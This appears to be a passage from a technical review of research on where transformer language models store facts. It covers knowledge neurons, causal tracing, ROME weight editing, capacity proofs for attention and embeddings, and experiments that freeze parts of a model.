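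A neuron might score high because of the prompt's grammar rather than the fact. To filter these out, Dai and colleagues used several differently worded prompts for each fact and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them. They adjusted the cut-off until each fact had two to five neurons on average, so their final average of 4.13 partly reflects this choice. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.23 neurons on average, compared with 0.09 for facts of different types. Some of the neurons therefore seem to be tied to the relation "capital of" rather than to Ireland in particular.

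Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Zeroing neurons chosen only for their high activation lowered it by 1.5%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because Dai and colleagues selected a fact's neurons by nearly the same quantity that their suppression test measured. For a single neuron, the integral above equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability when the neuron is set to zero.

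A drop of 29% is also modest. A model that gave "Dublin" a probability of 60% beforehand would still give it about 43% afterwards, which is often enough for a correct answer. Either most of what supports the fact is outside these neurons, or other neurons must be able to compensate for their loss. The search also covered only feed-forward neurons, so it could not have found a fact stored anywhere else.

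### Following a fact through GPT-2 XL

In February 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. For one fact, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and save all its activations.
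2. Run it again, but add random noise to the embeddings of the tokens in "The Space Needle", so that the model will probably no longer answer "Seattle".
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one saved activation at a chosen position and layer.
4. Record how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns, and repeat step 3 for all positions and layers.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When Meng and colleagues restored only the feed-forward contribution at that token, they recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 when they restored only the attention contribution. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

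These effects are measured for blocks of neighbouring layers rather than single layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) explains that in practice the method restores several layers at once, for example ten.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the restored information needed the later feed-forward layers. They restored the residual stream at the last subject token but held all the feed-forward outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, while restoring a higher layer worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values did not have a comparable effect. So the model must need the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network to get from the name to the answer.

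"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that each middle feed-forward layer takes in a representation of the subject and adds stored properties of that subject. Attention at higher layers then copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact equally well.

The tracing results also fit another explanation. "Space Needle" consists of several tokens, which the network has to combine into a representation of one landmark. If the middle feed-forward layers only combined the tokens, restoring their output would still bring back "Seattle", because a later part of the network could then supply the city. Causal tracing, like other forms of activation patching, therefore cannot show which weights store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle.

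### Writing a fact into one matrix

Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) to test their explanation by changing weights. The method treats the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, W, as an associative memory and inserts a new key-value pair, for example to make the model state that the Space Needle is in Paris. In GPT-2 XL, this matrix has about 10 million entries, less than 1% of the model.

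1. Choose the key k*. The experimenter runs the model on texts that end with "Space Needle" and records the activations of the layer's neurons at the last token. The average over 50 random openings is k*.
2. Choose the value v*. An optimizer searches for a vector that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
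3. Insert the pair by changing the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*).

Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The matrix C, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia, measures how strongly ordinary text activates each direction among the keys. Its inverse shifts the change away from directions that many other inputs use, to disturb other memories as little as possible.

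They tested the method on CounterFact, a collection of false statements of this kind. Each comes with rephrased prompts and with prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. For GPT-2 XL, the results were as follows:

| Edit | New answer more likely than old | Same, on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
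| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

ROME changed the target fact almost every time, and the change carried over to other wordings with little harm to similar subjects. Editing through knowledge neurons barely worked. ROME edits generalized best in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found its largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that these layers store the facts.

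However, the edit does not require a stored fact. If C is the identity matrix and k* has length one, the formula reduces to W + (v* − Wk*)k*ᵀ. With the key (0, 1) and the new value (0, −1), it produces the earlier edit that ruined the rotation matrix. The edit gives the requested answer whether or not the matrix stored a fact, so the last column of results above, which covers other inputs, is more informative than the first.

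The search for v* has a similar limitation, because it accepts any vector that makes the rest of the network output "Paris", whether or not this layer used to supply "Seattle". If "Seattle" came from another layer, a strong enough vector could still override that layer's contribution.

### Does an edit work best where the fact is?

If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, and editing works by changing what is stored, then an edit should succeed best at the layers with the strongest tracing effect for that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this prediction in January 2023 by comparing tracing effects with edit success for 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, answered correctly before editing. They measured success with the rewrite score, which is the increase in the probability of the edit's intended false answer as a fraction of the largest possible increase.

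At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and it was close to zero at most other layers. A regression on the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Knowing where tracing had located a fact therefore barely helped predict where an edit would succeed.

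The 0.1-point difference slightly overstates the case. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which leaves little variation for any other measure to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. There, the choice of layer explained much less of the variation (58.5% on average), and the tracing effect still added at most 3.2 points. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the true answer to a noisy prompt, which is almost the same task as causal tracing, but even then tracing added only about 3 points.

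These results conflict less with those of Meng and colleagues than they seem to. Meng and colleagues averaged over many facts and found that middle layers are good to edit, and Hase and colleagues agree that always choosing an early-to-middle layer works well. But where tracing locates a particular fact doesn't predict which layer is best to edit for that fact. Tracing located many facts at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 still changed them.

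A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If layer 17 adds a vector that points to "Seattle", an edit at layer 6 can add one that points more strongly to "Paris", and the sum will point to "Paris". Hase and colleagues propose a similar hypothesis, that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. If so, a successful edit at layer 6 would show that the layer can store the fact, but not that it stored the fact before the edit.

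Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further and edited randomly chosen places. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Earlier work had identified the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch did the same with random heads, it usually had no noticeable effect, so the 16 heads seemed to be special.

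They then replaced the fixed vector with the best edit they could find for a given set of heads. To find it, they trained the model to prefer truthful answers while allowing changes only at those heads. Editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the selected ones, and both came close to an edit with no restriction on heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the unrestricted edit, and none of the five had stood out in the original selection.

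The experiment tested attention heads, and truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a fact, so the result does not directly refute a claim about feed-forward layers. But it shows a weakness in the method, because an optimizer that can adjust a part of the network with strong influence on the output can produce a behaviour from many places. ROME optimizes v* in much the same way. A successful edit is evidence of where a fact is stored only if equally well-optimized edits fail elsewhere, and the rewrite scores at other layers of GPT-J suggest that they often succeed.

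The same objection applies to the rival view that attention stores the facts. *The AI Hippocampus* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language models, lists storage in feed-forward layers and storage in attention as competing hypotheses. Its evidence for attention includes the truthfulness heads in Alpaca, the result that Wang and Veitch re-examined.

### The same methods find grammar

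If feed-forward neurons specifically store facts, the methods that find these neurons should give a different result for a skill. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammatical agreement, such as the choice between "this" and "these" before a noun.

In BERT, they found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. Their search identified the plural neuron for every set of prompts that called for "these" or "those". Zeroing it made plural words in general less likely, including words such as "both" and "several" that were not used in the search. By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as concentrated as facts, and its neurons were in the same upper layers.

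Grammatical agreement is a skill, so the method finds neurons that influence an answer whether the model recalls that answer or works it out. The trace formula also fails to distinguish between these two cases.

Zeroing the neurons rarely changed the model's choice. In the most affected set of sentences, BERT preferred the grammatical form 94.8% of the time, down from 100%. Zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, although "scattered" can grammatically precede a singular noun. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together, not the grammatical rule. They also cite tests in which attempts to edit facts through knowledge neurons succeeded between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset.

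Niu and colleagues also criticized ROME. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But when a text began with "Ottawa", the model's continuation still named Ottawa as the capital of Canada. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that ROME changes associations between particular tokens, and that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

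These failures are serious for anyone who wants to update a model, but they have different implications for storage. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME edits an association in only one direction, so the reversed sentence requires a second edit. A model could store "Canada → Ottawa" and "Ottawa → Canada" as separate entries, just as a printed dictionary has separate sections for translating from and into French. Editing one entry would then leave the other unchanged, and both would still be stored knowledge. The toothache example may have a similar explanation, since ROME takes its key from the subject's tokens and a new subject may produce a different key.

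The failures do show that ROME changed only part of what the model knows about Canada's capital. If the aim is to find where a fact is stored, not just one way the model retrieves it, the edit has missed something.

### Edits that last

Supporters of localization reply that a changed answer is too easy a test. An edit may hide a fact without removing it, and the fact may then return after a little further training. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that location matters for this reason. It reports that edits to the lookup step, the feed-forward layers that add properties to a subject, resist relearning better than edits to other components.

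This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who measured how much an edit changed the answer, not how long the change lasted. If much of a fact's information survived elsewhere in the model, the model should recover the fact quickly, because further training would only have to restore access to that information. Resistance to relearning is therefore better evidence of where a fact was stored than a changed answer is.

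Difficulty relearning a fact isn't conclusive evidence that an edit erased it, because the edit may have damaged the layer so much that it learns everything more slowly. An experimenter could check for this by teaching the edited model new facts of the same kind and comparing the learning speeds. If the model learned the new facts easily and relearned the old ones no faster, little of the old information would seem to remain.

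### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

A more direct approach is to explain how the feed-forward weights turn a name into a fact. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this in *Fact Finding* (December 2023) with Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. They chose a narrow task in which the model has to name the sport an athlete plays.

In one study of a language model, five feed-forward layers took in a combined representation of the tokens in an athlete's name. On a filtered set of athletes, these layers alone recovered the right sport 86% of the time. This is stronger evidence that feed-forward layers store facts than an edit is, because the model learned these weights in training, while an edit adds weights computed by a researcher. The layers must contribute a good deal of the link between names and sports, unless the representation they received already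 contained it.

But Nanda and colleagues judged that they had mostly failed to explain how the individual neurons produced the answers, though they ruled out some simple hypotheses. One difficulty is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many of them. A neuron then takes part in recalling many unrelated athletes, so its activation has no single meaning.

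The task itself may be a deeper obstacle. In a later part of the series, Google DeepMind's researchers ask what kinds of explanation are possible for pure memorization. When a network adds two numbers, intermediate results such as a carried digit are meaningful because the same step helps with sums the network has never seen. But an athlete's name is a poor guide to their sport, so a network that has memorized the pairs can use any intermediate grouping of names that leads to the right answers, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

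Readable neurons are not the best evidence that feed-forward layers store facts. Geva and colleagues found clear patterns in keys, but we would expect recurring patterns from general processing at least as much as from stored facts. Weights that hold a list of arbitrary facts may well be unreadable one neuron at a time, so failing to read them doesn't count against storage in these layers.

### Newer evidence

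The models in these experiments had about 7 billion weights or fewer, and Hase and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not apply to models larger than GPT-J. Later work has mostly refined the methods. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, which researchers hope will be easier to interpret than neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these features with the feed-forward layer's own key-value pairs and finds the pairs nearly as easy to interpret. This supports treating single pairs as meaningful units, but it doesn't show that they store facts, because a meaningful unit can also be part of a skill.

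*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to models that process images as well as text. It measures how well zeroing the selected neurons suppresses the target knowledge and how much other knowledge survives. One earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge but was worse at suppressing the target. Both measures are needed because a method can preserve other facts simply by selecting neurons that have little to do with any fact.

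Some recent results also point to differences between models and between matrices. In the knock-out experiments on Qwen-2.5-1.5B described earlier, the early attention layers mattered as well as the feed-forward ones. Jia and colleagues report that, in a 2024 study, changing the keys in feed-forward layers was generally a more effective way to edit a model than changing the values. This is a problem for inferring where facts are stored from where editing works best. ROME edits the second matrix, which holds the values, but by that inference the facts would now have to be in the first matrix, which holds the keys.

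### How the evidence compares with the criteria

Changing a single feed-forward matrix is enough to make a model state a new fact in several wordings, so feed-forward layers can hold facts. This does not fully establish sufficiency, because that criterion concerns weights that training produced. The five layers from Pythia come closest to meeting it, but they received their input from other trained weights. In the small transformers discussed earlier, moving old feed-forward weights into a newer model restored some memorized sequences. This is a more direct test, but it did not involve facts.

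The evidence that recall requires facts stored in feed-forward layers is weaker. Zeroing a fact's knowledge neurons left the correct answer with about 70% of its original probability. Causal tracing with feed-forward layers blocked shows that recall depends on what those layers compute at the subject's last token, but this would also be true if they only identified the subject. ROME doesn't test necessity, because it overrides the old answer without showing that the model has lost the source of that answer.

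Whether an edit counts as specific depends on what it is supposed to leave unchanged. ROME changed one subject's answer and lowered accuracy on similar subjects by less than three percentage points, which would be hard to achieve if the edited matrix did only general processing. But its edits were also too narrow, because they did not carry over to reversed sentences or synonyms. Knowledge neurons fail the test of separating facts from skills, because the search that finds them also finds neurons for plural nouns.

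Feed-forward layers therefore plausibly store many facts in the models tested. The evidence that they can store facts is much stronger than the evidence that no other part of the model does. Most of these experiments searched or edited only feed-forward layers, so they leave open whether attention weights or embeddings could also store facts.

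## Could the same facts be stored in attention weights or embeddings instead?

Attention matrices and embeddings have the capacity to store facts, according to proofs about small networks and experiments with models trained on invented facts. So capacity alone doesn't show that facts must be stored in the feed-forward layers.

### How many associations fit in one matrix

An attention head's OV matrix is a linear map, so it can store facts as a sum of outer products, as Kohonen's memory does. Recall is exact when the keys are orthogonal, but a d-dimensional space can hold at most d orthogonal keys. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (December 2024), shows that a d-by-d matrix can store far more than d associations if some crosstalk between them is acceptable.

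In their setting, each input token x has a random vector e of length one, and each possible output token has a random vector u of length one. If f(x) is the output that belongs with x, the memory is

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ,

with the sum over all N associations. To recall an association, one multiplies W by e_x and picks the output token whose vector has the largest dot product with the result. The result does not have to equal the stored vector. It only has to match the right answer better than it matches any other.

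This tolerance lets the matrix store about d² associations. The margin is the right answer's score minus the score of one wrong answer. The outer product for x contributes about 1 to the margin. Every other stored pair contributes crosstalk, which is the overlap between two keys times the overlap between two answers. Random unit vectors in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d, so each piece of crosstalk is about 1/d. The pieces have random signs and partly cancel, so N of them add up to about √N/d. This total stays well below 1 as long as N is well below d².

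Nichani and colleagues calculate that the margin has a mean of 1 and a variance of

2/d + 1/d² + 2(N − 2)/d².

With d = 1,000 and N = 10,000 associations, the margin's variance is 0.022 and its standard deviation is about 0.15. A wrong answer would win only if the margin fell almost seven standard deviations below its mean. If the keys had to be at right angles, the same matrix could store only 1,000 associations. When N = d², or a million associations, the standard deviation is about 1.4 and recall often fails. The right answer has to score higher than every wrong one for every key, so the theorem requires d² to exceed N by a factor that grows with the logarithm of N.

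The result also assumes that no two inputs share an output. If many do, the overlap between answers is often 1 instead of 1/√d, which increases crosstalk and can reduce the capacity to about d.

A feed-forward layer with m neurons can store about md associations, up to logarithmic factors. Its nonlinear function can reduce crosstalk by raising the overlap between keys to a higher power, so that an overlap of 0.1, for example, becomes 0.001 when cubed. The layer has 2md weights and the single matrix has d², so in both cases capacity is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Capacity is therefore no reason to expect facts in one kind of matrix rather than the other.

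### Two ways to store the same facts

Factual recall usually takes more than a single lookup, because a question names both a subject and a relation. Nichani and colleagues modelled this with S subjects and R relations, giving S × R facts. Each prompt contains one subject token and one relation token at random positions among noise tokens, followed by an end marker. The model must output the matching answer. Each relation has its own set of at most D possible answers, and these sets don't overlap. The model has one attention layer and one feed-forward layer, and its embeddings are random and fixed.

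They proved that such a model can reach 100% accuracy with the facts in its attention weights and no feed-forward layer at all. The construction works as follows:

1. Each head is responsible for some of the subject and relation tokens. Its QK matrix makes the end marker attend to those tokens and ignore the noise.
2. The head's OV matrix maps each of those tokens to the sum of all answers that are compatible with it. "France" might give "Paris" plus "euro", and "capital" might give "Paris" plus "Rome" plus "Lima".
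3. The residual stream adds these outputs together. "Paris" now has a score of about 2, and the other candidates have about 1.

The answer sets of different relations do not overlap, so only one answer can be compatible with both the subject and the relation.

This model's OV matrices store one association between "France" and its answers and another between "capital" and its answers. The model recalls Paris only by adding the two, because no part of it links "France" and "capital" jointly to Paris. Removing the first association would damage recall of every fact about France, and removing the second would damage recall of every capital. The attention weights do hold the facts, but an experimenter would not find weights that hold only one fact.

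In a second theorem, the feed-forward layer stores the facts. The OV matrices now act together as the identity, so attention copies the subject's vector and the relation's vector to the end marker's position and adds them. The feed-forward layer uses the sum as a key and returns the answer. This resembles the usual account of factual recall, in which attention moves information and feed-forward layers look things up.

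Both constructions answer every question correctly, so a model's answers do not show which one it uses. Zeroing the attention weights would not distinguish them, because it would destroy recall in both. Exchanging weights would distinguish them, because new facts would require new OV matrices in the first construction and a new feed-forward layer in the second.

### Trading one kind of weight for another

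In these models, attention has 4Hd·d_h weights and the feed-forward layer has 2md, where d is the embedding length, H is the number of heads, d_h is the length of each head's query, key and value vectors, and m is the number of feed-forward neurons. If d is 64 and the model has four heads of length 16 and 256 neurons, attention has 4 × 4 × 64 × 16 = 16,384 weights and the feed-forward layer has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768, the usual ratio of one to two. Doubling the heads and halving the neurons reverses the ratio and leaves the total at 49,152. Combining 32 subjects with 32 relations gives 1,024 facts, so both models have 48 weights per fact.

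Nichani and colleagues trained models of many shapes on a set of this size, with eight possible answers per relation. Models reached an accuracy close to 1 whether they had fewer feed-forward weights and more attention weights or the reverse, though every model needed a minimum amount of attention.

Both theorems require H × d_h to be at least on the order of S + R, which is 64 here. The four heads in the example above also give 64, but this is not an exact threshold because the theorems leave out constants and logarithms. Attention needs this minimum to distinguish the subject and relation tokens from the noise. The minimum depends on the number of subjects and relations, not on the number of facts connecting them. With 1,000 subjects, going from 10 relations to 20 doubles the number of facts but raises S + R only from 1,010 to 1,020.

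Under the swap test, this minimum counts as part of the skill of reading the question, because it would stay the same if every fact about the subjects changed. One could still call it a kind of knowledge, since training also has to teach the model which tokens are subjects.

The experiment shows that enough room in either part of the network can make up for a lack of room in the other. It does not show where a model stores facts when both parts have plenty of room, because it compared separately trained models and did not swap weights between them. Some indirect evidence suggests that models use both parts. Across models of many shapes, the number of facts a model could learn grew in proportion to its total number of weights, which would be surprising if one kind of weight stored no facts.

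### Attention without feed-forward layers

The attention-only construction requires answers that fall into separate sets. In *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre drop this assumption and prove that one attention layer can link at least H × d_h + d arbitrary input sequences of any length, each to a chosen next token.

The proof treats choosing the output matrices W_O as solving a system of linear equations. For each sequence, the attention heads produce a vector that W_O then multiplies. If these vectors are linearly independent, some W_O maps each of them to an output that gives the correct next token. W_O therefore stores the associations in this construction. The query and key matrices only have to make the sequences distinguishable, and very simple ones are enough.

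With 20 heads, d = 10 and d_h = 10, attention has 8,000 weights, but the theorem guarantees storage of only 210 associations. Trained models stored more, and their capacity grew with the square of d_h instead of linearly as the theorem predicts. These models were tiny, with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and two-token inputs, so they had only 2,500 possible sequences to learn.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity on a much larger scale. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and trained language models on them from scratch. Each person has a birth date (67,200 possibilities), a birth city (200), a university (300), a major (100), an employer (263) and a working city determined by the employer. Specifying one person's attributes therefore takes about 47 bits, plus a few more for the name. Because the attributes are random, a model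 cannot infer them and has to store them.

Allen-Zhu and Li used a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. GPT-2 models of many sizes stored about 2 bits per weight once they had seen each fact 1,000 times. At this rate, a model with 100 million weights could hold the details of nearly four million people. After fine-tuning, the models could use the knowledge to answer questions, so they had not simply memorized the wording.

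With 1,000 exposures per fact, all the models still stored close to 2 bits per weight when their feed-forward layers were shrunk or removed entirely. Models without these layers stored less in total because they had fewer weights.

In the models without feed-forward layers, the facts could be stored only in the attention weights or the embeddings. The name embeddings cannot have held much. The biographies combine 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 last names, so in a set of one million people, about 2,500 share each first name. The embedding of "Anya" therefore cannot contain the birthday of one particular Anya. The model has to combine the parts of a name before it can retrieve anything about that person, and the attention weights very probably hold most of the facts it retrieves.

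The figure of 2 bits depends on frequent repetition. With 100 exposures per fact, GPT-2 models stored about 1 bit per weight, 1.3 times as much as LLaMA and Mistral models. Further experiments traced the shortfall to the gated feed-forward layers in these newer designs. Architecture therefore affects how well a model stores facts it has seen less often, even if the difference disappears with enough training.

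*How much can language models memorize?* estimates a higher capacity than Allen-Zhu and Li did, about 3.6 bits per weight for GPT-style models. This estimate covers everything a model retains about a dataset when there is no general pattern to learn, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight.

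If a nearly full standard transformer stores 2 bits per weight on average, leaving the embeddings aside, some of its facts are probably in the attention weights. Feed-forward weights make up two thirds of each layer, so they would have to hold about 3 bits each if the attention weights held nothing. That would be too much if 2 bits is close to the limit for both kinds of weight, though nobody has shown that the limit applies to each kind separately. A model with capacity to spare could keep all its facts in either the feed-forward or the attention weights.

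### Facts in the embeddings

Nichani, Lee and Bietti fixed their models' embeddings at random values, so the embeddings could not store any facts. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues let the model learn its embeddings and found that each subject's embedding stores the facts about it, while the feed-forward layer only selects the one that answers the question.

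The proof starts with a subject embedding made of R blocks, one for each relation. A person's embedding might have blocks for birthplace, occupation and native language, each containing the code of the right answer. The feed-forward layer suppresses every block except the one for the relation in the prompt, which it passes on. Attention heads can also do this selection, and the model then needs no feed-forward layer. With N subjects, the embedding length and the feed-forward layer's width need to grow only as R log N.

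This construction moves the facts to another part of the model without reducing the storage they need. The embedding table has one row for every subject, so its total size grows in proportion to N × R × log N, which is about what a lookup table in the feed-forward weights would need.

To test whether training produces this solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with up to 16 relations. Learned embeddings of length 128 were enough for perfect recall of all 65,536 facts. At that length, the subject embeddings contain 524,288 weights. Each fact takes up to 12 bits to specify, so the embeddings would have to store about 1.5 bits per weight, which is plausible given the capacities measured elsewhere. When the researchers froze the embeddings at random values, the model needed a length of 512 to learn the same number of facts, because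 the attention and feed-forward weights had to store them.

For eight relations, the required length grew by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the number of subjects when the embeddings were learned, but roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the embeddings were frozen and the feed-forward layer had a fixed width.

Two further experiments examined where the facts were. In the first, a linear map fitted separately for each relation read the right answers from the learned subject embeddings almost perfectly, even for subjects not used to fit it. On frozen embeddings, the same procedure did no better than chance. The learned embeddings therefore contain the information, but this does not show that the model uses it.

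The other experiment resembles half of a swap test. The experimenters froze a trained model, drew up a new set of random facts and changed only the subject embeddings, calculating new ones to represent those facts. The model then recalled a substantial share of the new facts without further training, so the feed-forward layer could not have been a table of the old ones. Dugan and colleagues got the opposite result in their own small transformers. When they replaced the feed-forward layer, the new facts came with it. Both groups used one-layer models, but the facts were in different places because Dugan's group built them into the feed-forward weights, while the other group let the model learn its embeddings.

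Models that were too small also made different errors depending on where they stored the facts. When the embeddings were learned but too short, most errors were true facts about the right subject that answered a different question, such as an occupation instead of a birthplace. At about 57% accuracy, these made up 84% of errors with learned embeddings and 39% with frozen ones. In principle, researchers could use such errors to study how a model stores facts without inspecting its internals, but Ravfogel and colleagues have not tried this on full-sized language models.

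Embeddings are less suitable for questions that take several steps, such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" The embedding of x contains his wife's name but not her mother's. To answer in one pass, the model must either store the answers to all such two-step questions in the embedding of x (256 answers if there are 16 relations) or have a large lookup table in its later layers. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it needs neither, because it can then read her mother's name from the embedding of the wife's name.

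In ordinary language models, embeddings face the same obstacle as in the invented biographies, because most names consist of several tokens that many people and places share. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore suggest that a similar structure might form in the middle layers, after the model has combined the parts of a name. They tested five open models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights by training linear probes to predict a subject's attributes from the activation at the last token of its name. They scored the probes by averaging 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a score of 1 means the right answer always came first. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer, which was usually 50–80% of the way through the network.

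The rise from 0.44 to 0.69 suggests that later layers add much of the information. Some of the score at the input may come from the names themselves, because a surname often indicates a person's nationality or language. The probes measure activations, so the added information could have come from feed-forward layers, attention layers or both.

### What training chooses

The proofs and the purpose-built models show that facts can be stored in any of the three places. To find out where training tends to put them, some researchers freeze one part of a model and measure how much the rest can still learn.

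*Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, by Dong, Noci and colleagues, compares a standard transformer with three restricted versions. Frozen-MLP keeps the feed-forward weights at their random starting values. Frozen-QK does the same with the query and key matrices but still trains the value matrices. MixiT replaces the attention pattern with a fixed random one that does not depend on the input. All four models had to memorize 262,144 random key-value pairs, each containing 9 bits of information. In a separate task, they had to find a value in a prompt that listed up to 30 pairs.

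| Model | Memorization accuracy | Bits per trainable weight | Trainable weights | Retrieval from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 2.98 | 790,400 | 100% |
| Frozen-MLP | 19% | 1.13 | 394,880 | 100% |
| Frozen-QK | 69% | 2.25 | 724,352 | 97% |
| MixiT | 67% | 2.18 | 724,736 | 11% |

Freezing the feed-forward weights ruined memorization but left retrieval from the prompt intact. MixiT, which fixes the attention pattern instead, memorized two thirds of the pairs but could hardly retrieve anything from the prompt. This is good evidence that the two parts specialize when training starts from scratch. Feed-forward weights are much better at memorizing arbitrary pairs, and retrieving something from the prompt requires attention that responds to the input.

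Frozen-MLP memorized less partly because it had only half as many trainable weights as the standard model. But if each of those weights had stored as much as one in the standard model, Frozen-MLP's accuracy would have been about 50%, not 19%. The true difference in storage per weight may be even larger, because the standard model memorized every pair and might have been able to store more.

However, the Frozen-MLP result reflects other trained weights as well as attention. The difference in trainable weights between the standard model and Frozen-QK implies that the query and key matrices have 66,048 weights. If the value and output matrices have as many, as is usual, attention has about 132,000 weights, and most of the other 263,000 trainable weights in Frozen-MLP must be embeddings. The feed-forward layers, with about 395,500 weights, were therefore about three times as large as the attention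 layers. Attention might have scored better if the two groups had been the same size.

Query and key matrices hold only 8% of the trainable weights, but freezing them lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points. Dong and colleagues conclude that attention and feed-forward layers work together to memorize. The drop in accuracy doesn't show whether the trained query and key matrices store some of the pairs or produce more distinct keys for the feed-forward layers to look up, because freezing them would reduce accuracy in either case.

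Frozen-MLP did poorly, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li found that models without feed-forward layers store facts as densely as others. These results may not conflict, because the experiments differ in several ways. Allen-Zhu and Li removed the feed-forward layers, while the Frozen-MLP experiment left them in place with random weights, so they continued to alter the residual stream. Allen-Zhu and Li also showed their models each biographical fact 1,000 times. Attention may be able to store as much per weight as feed-forward layers but need more training to do so. If so, the feed-forward layers in an ordinary model would absorb most facts before attention could, because they learn them faster. Neither experiment tests this directly.

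The Pythia experiment described earlier, from *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by Huang, Yang and Potts, started with a model already trained on ordinary text. With its attention weights frozen, the model still memorized 80% as much of a frequently repeated passage as it did with nothing frozen, so it could largely reuse the attention it had already learned. But when a passage appeared only once in 50,000 examples, training either the feed-forward weights or the attention weights alone was not enough for the model to memorize it.

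The experiment gave the feed-forward group twice as many weights as the attention group, and it also left 48% of the model's weights out of both groups. Nearly all of the omitted weights are in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They stayed frozen whichever group was trained, so the experiment could not detect storage there.

Huang and colleagues also studied a model in which no weights were frozen. They continued training two copies of Pythia 160M on the same text, but added extra passages to one copy's training data. Then they gave both copies the opening words of a memorized passage and fed activations from the copy that had memorized it into a single layer of the other. If that layer then produced the right next token, its weights were adequate for recalling the passage even though they had never learned it.

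In most attention and feed-forward layers, weights from the copy that had never learned the passage worked in more than half of the cases where the memorizing copy's weights did. The share was only about 30% in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, so Huang and colleagues infer that these layers probably store some of the memorized text. If they are right, ordinary training put new text into both kinds of weights, mostly near the input. But the evidence covers only the next one or two tokens of a passage. Changing a single layer almost never made the copy that hadn't learned the passage produce four memorized tokens in a row.

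## What do attention weights in trained language models contain?

Attention weights can store facts in small models, and in the construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti they store all the facts. In a trained language model, attention weights also have to move information between positions. A head that helps the model answer "Paris" may therefore store the fact, or it may only move a fact that is stored in other weights.

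In each attention head, the QK matrices determine which positions the head reads, and the OV matrices determine what it writes. One could classify QK as processing and OV as content. If this division were right, an experimenter could look for facts in the OV matrices and ignore the other attention weights.

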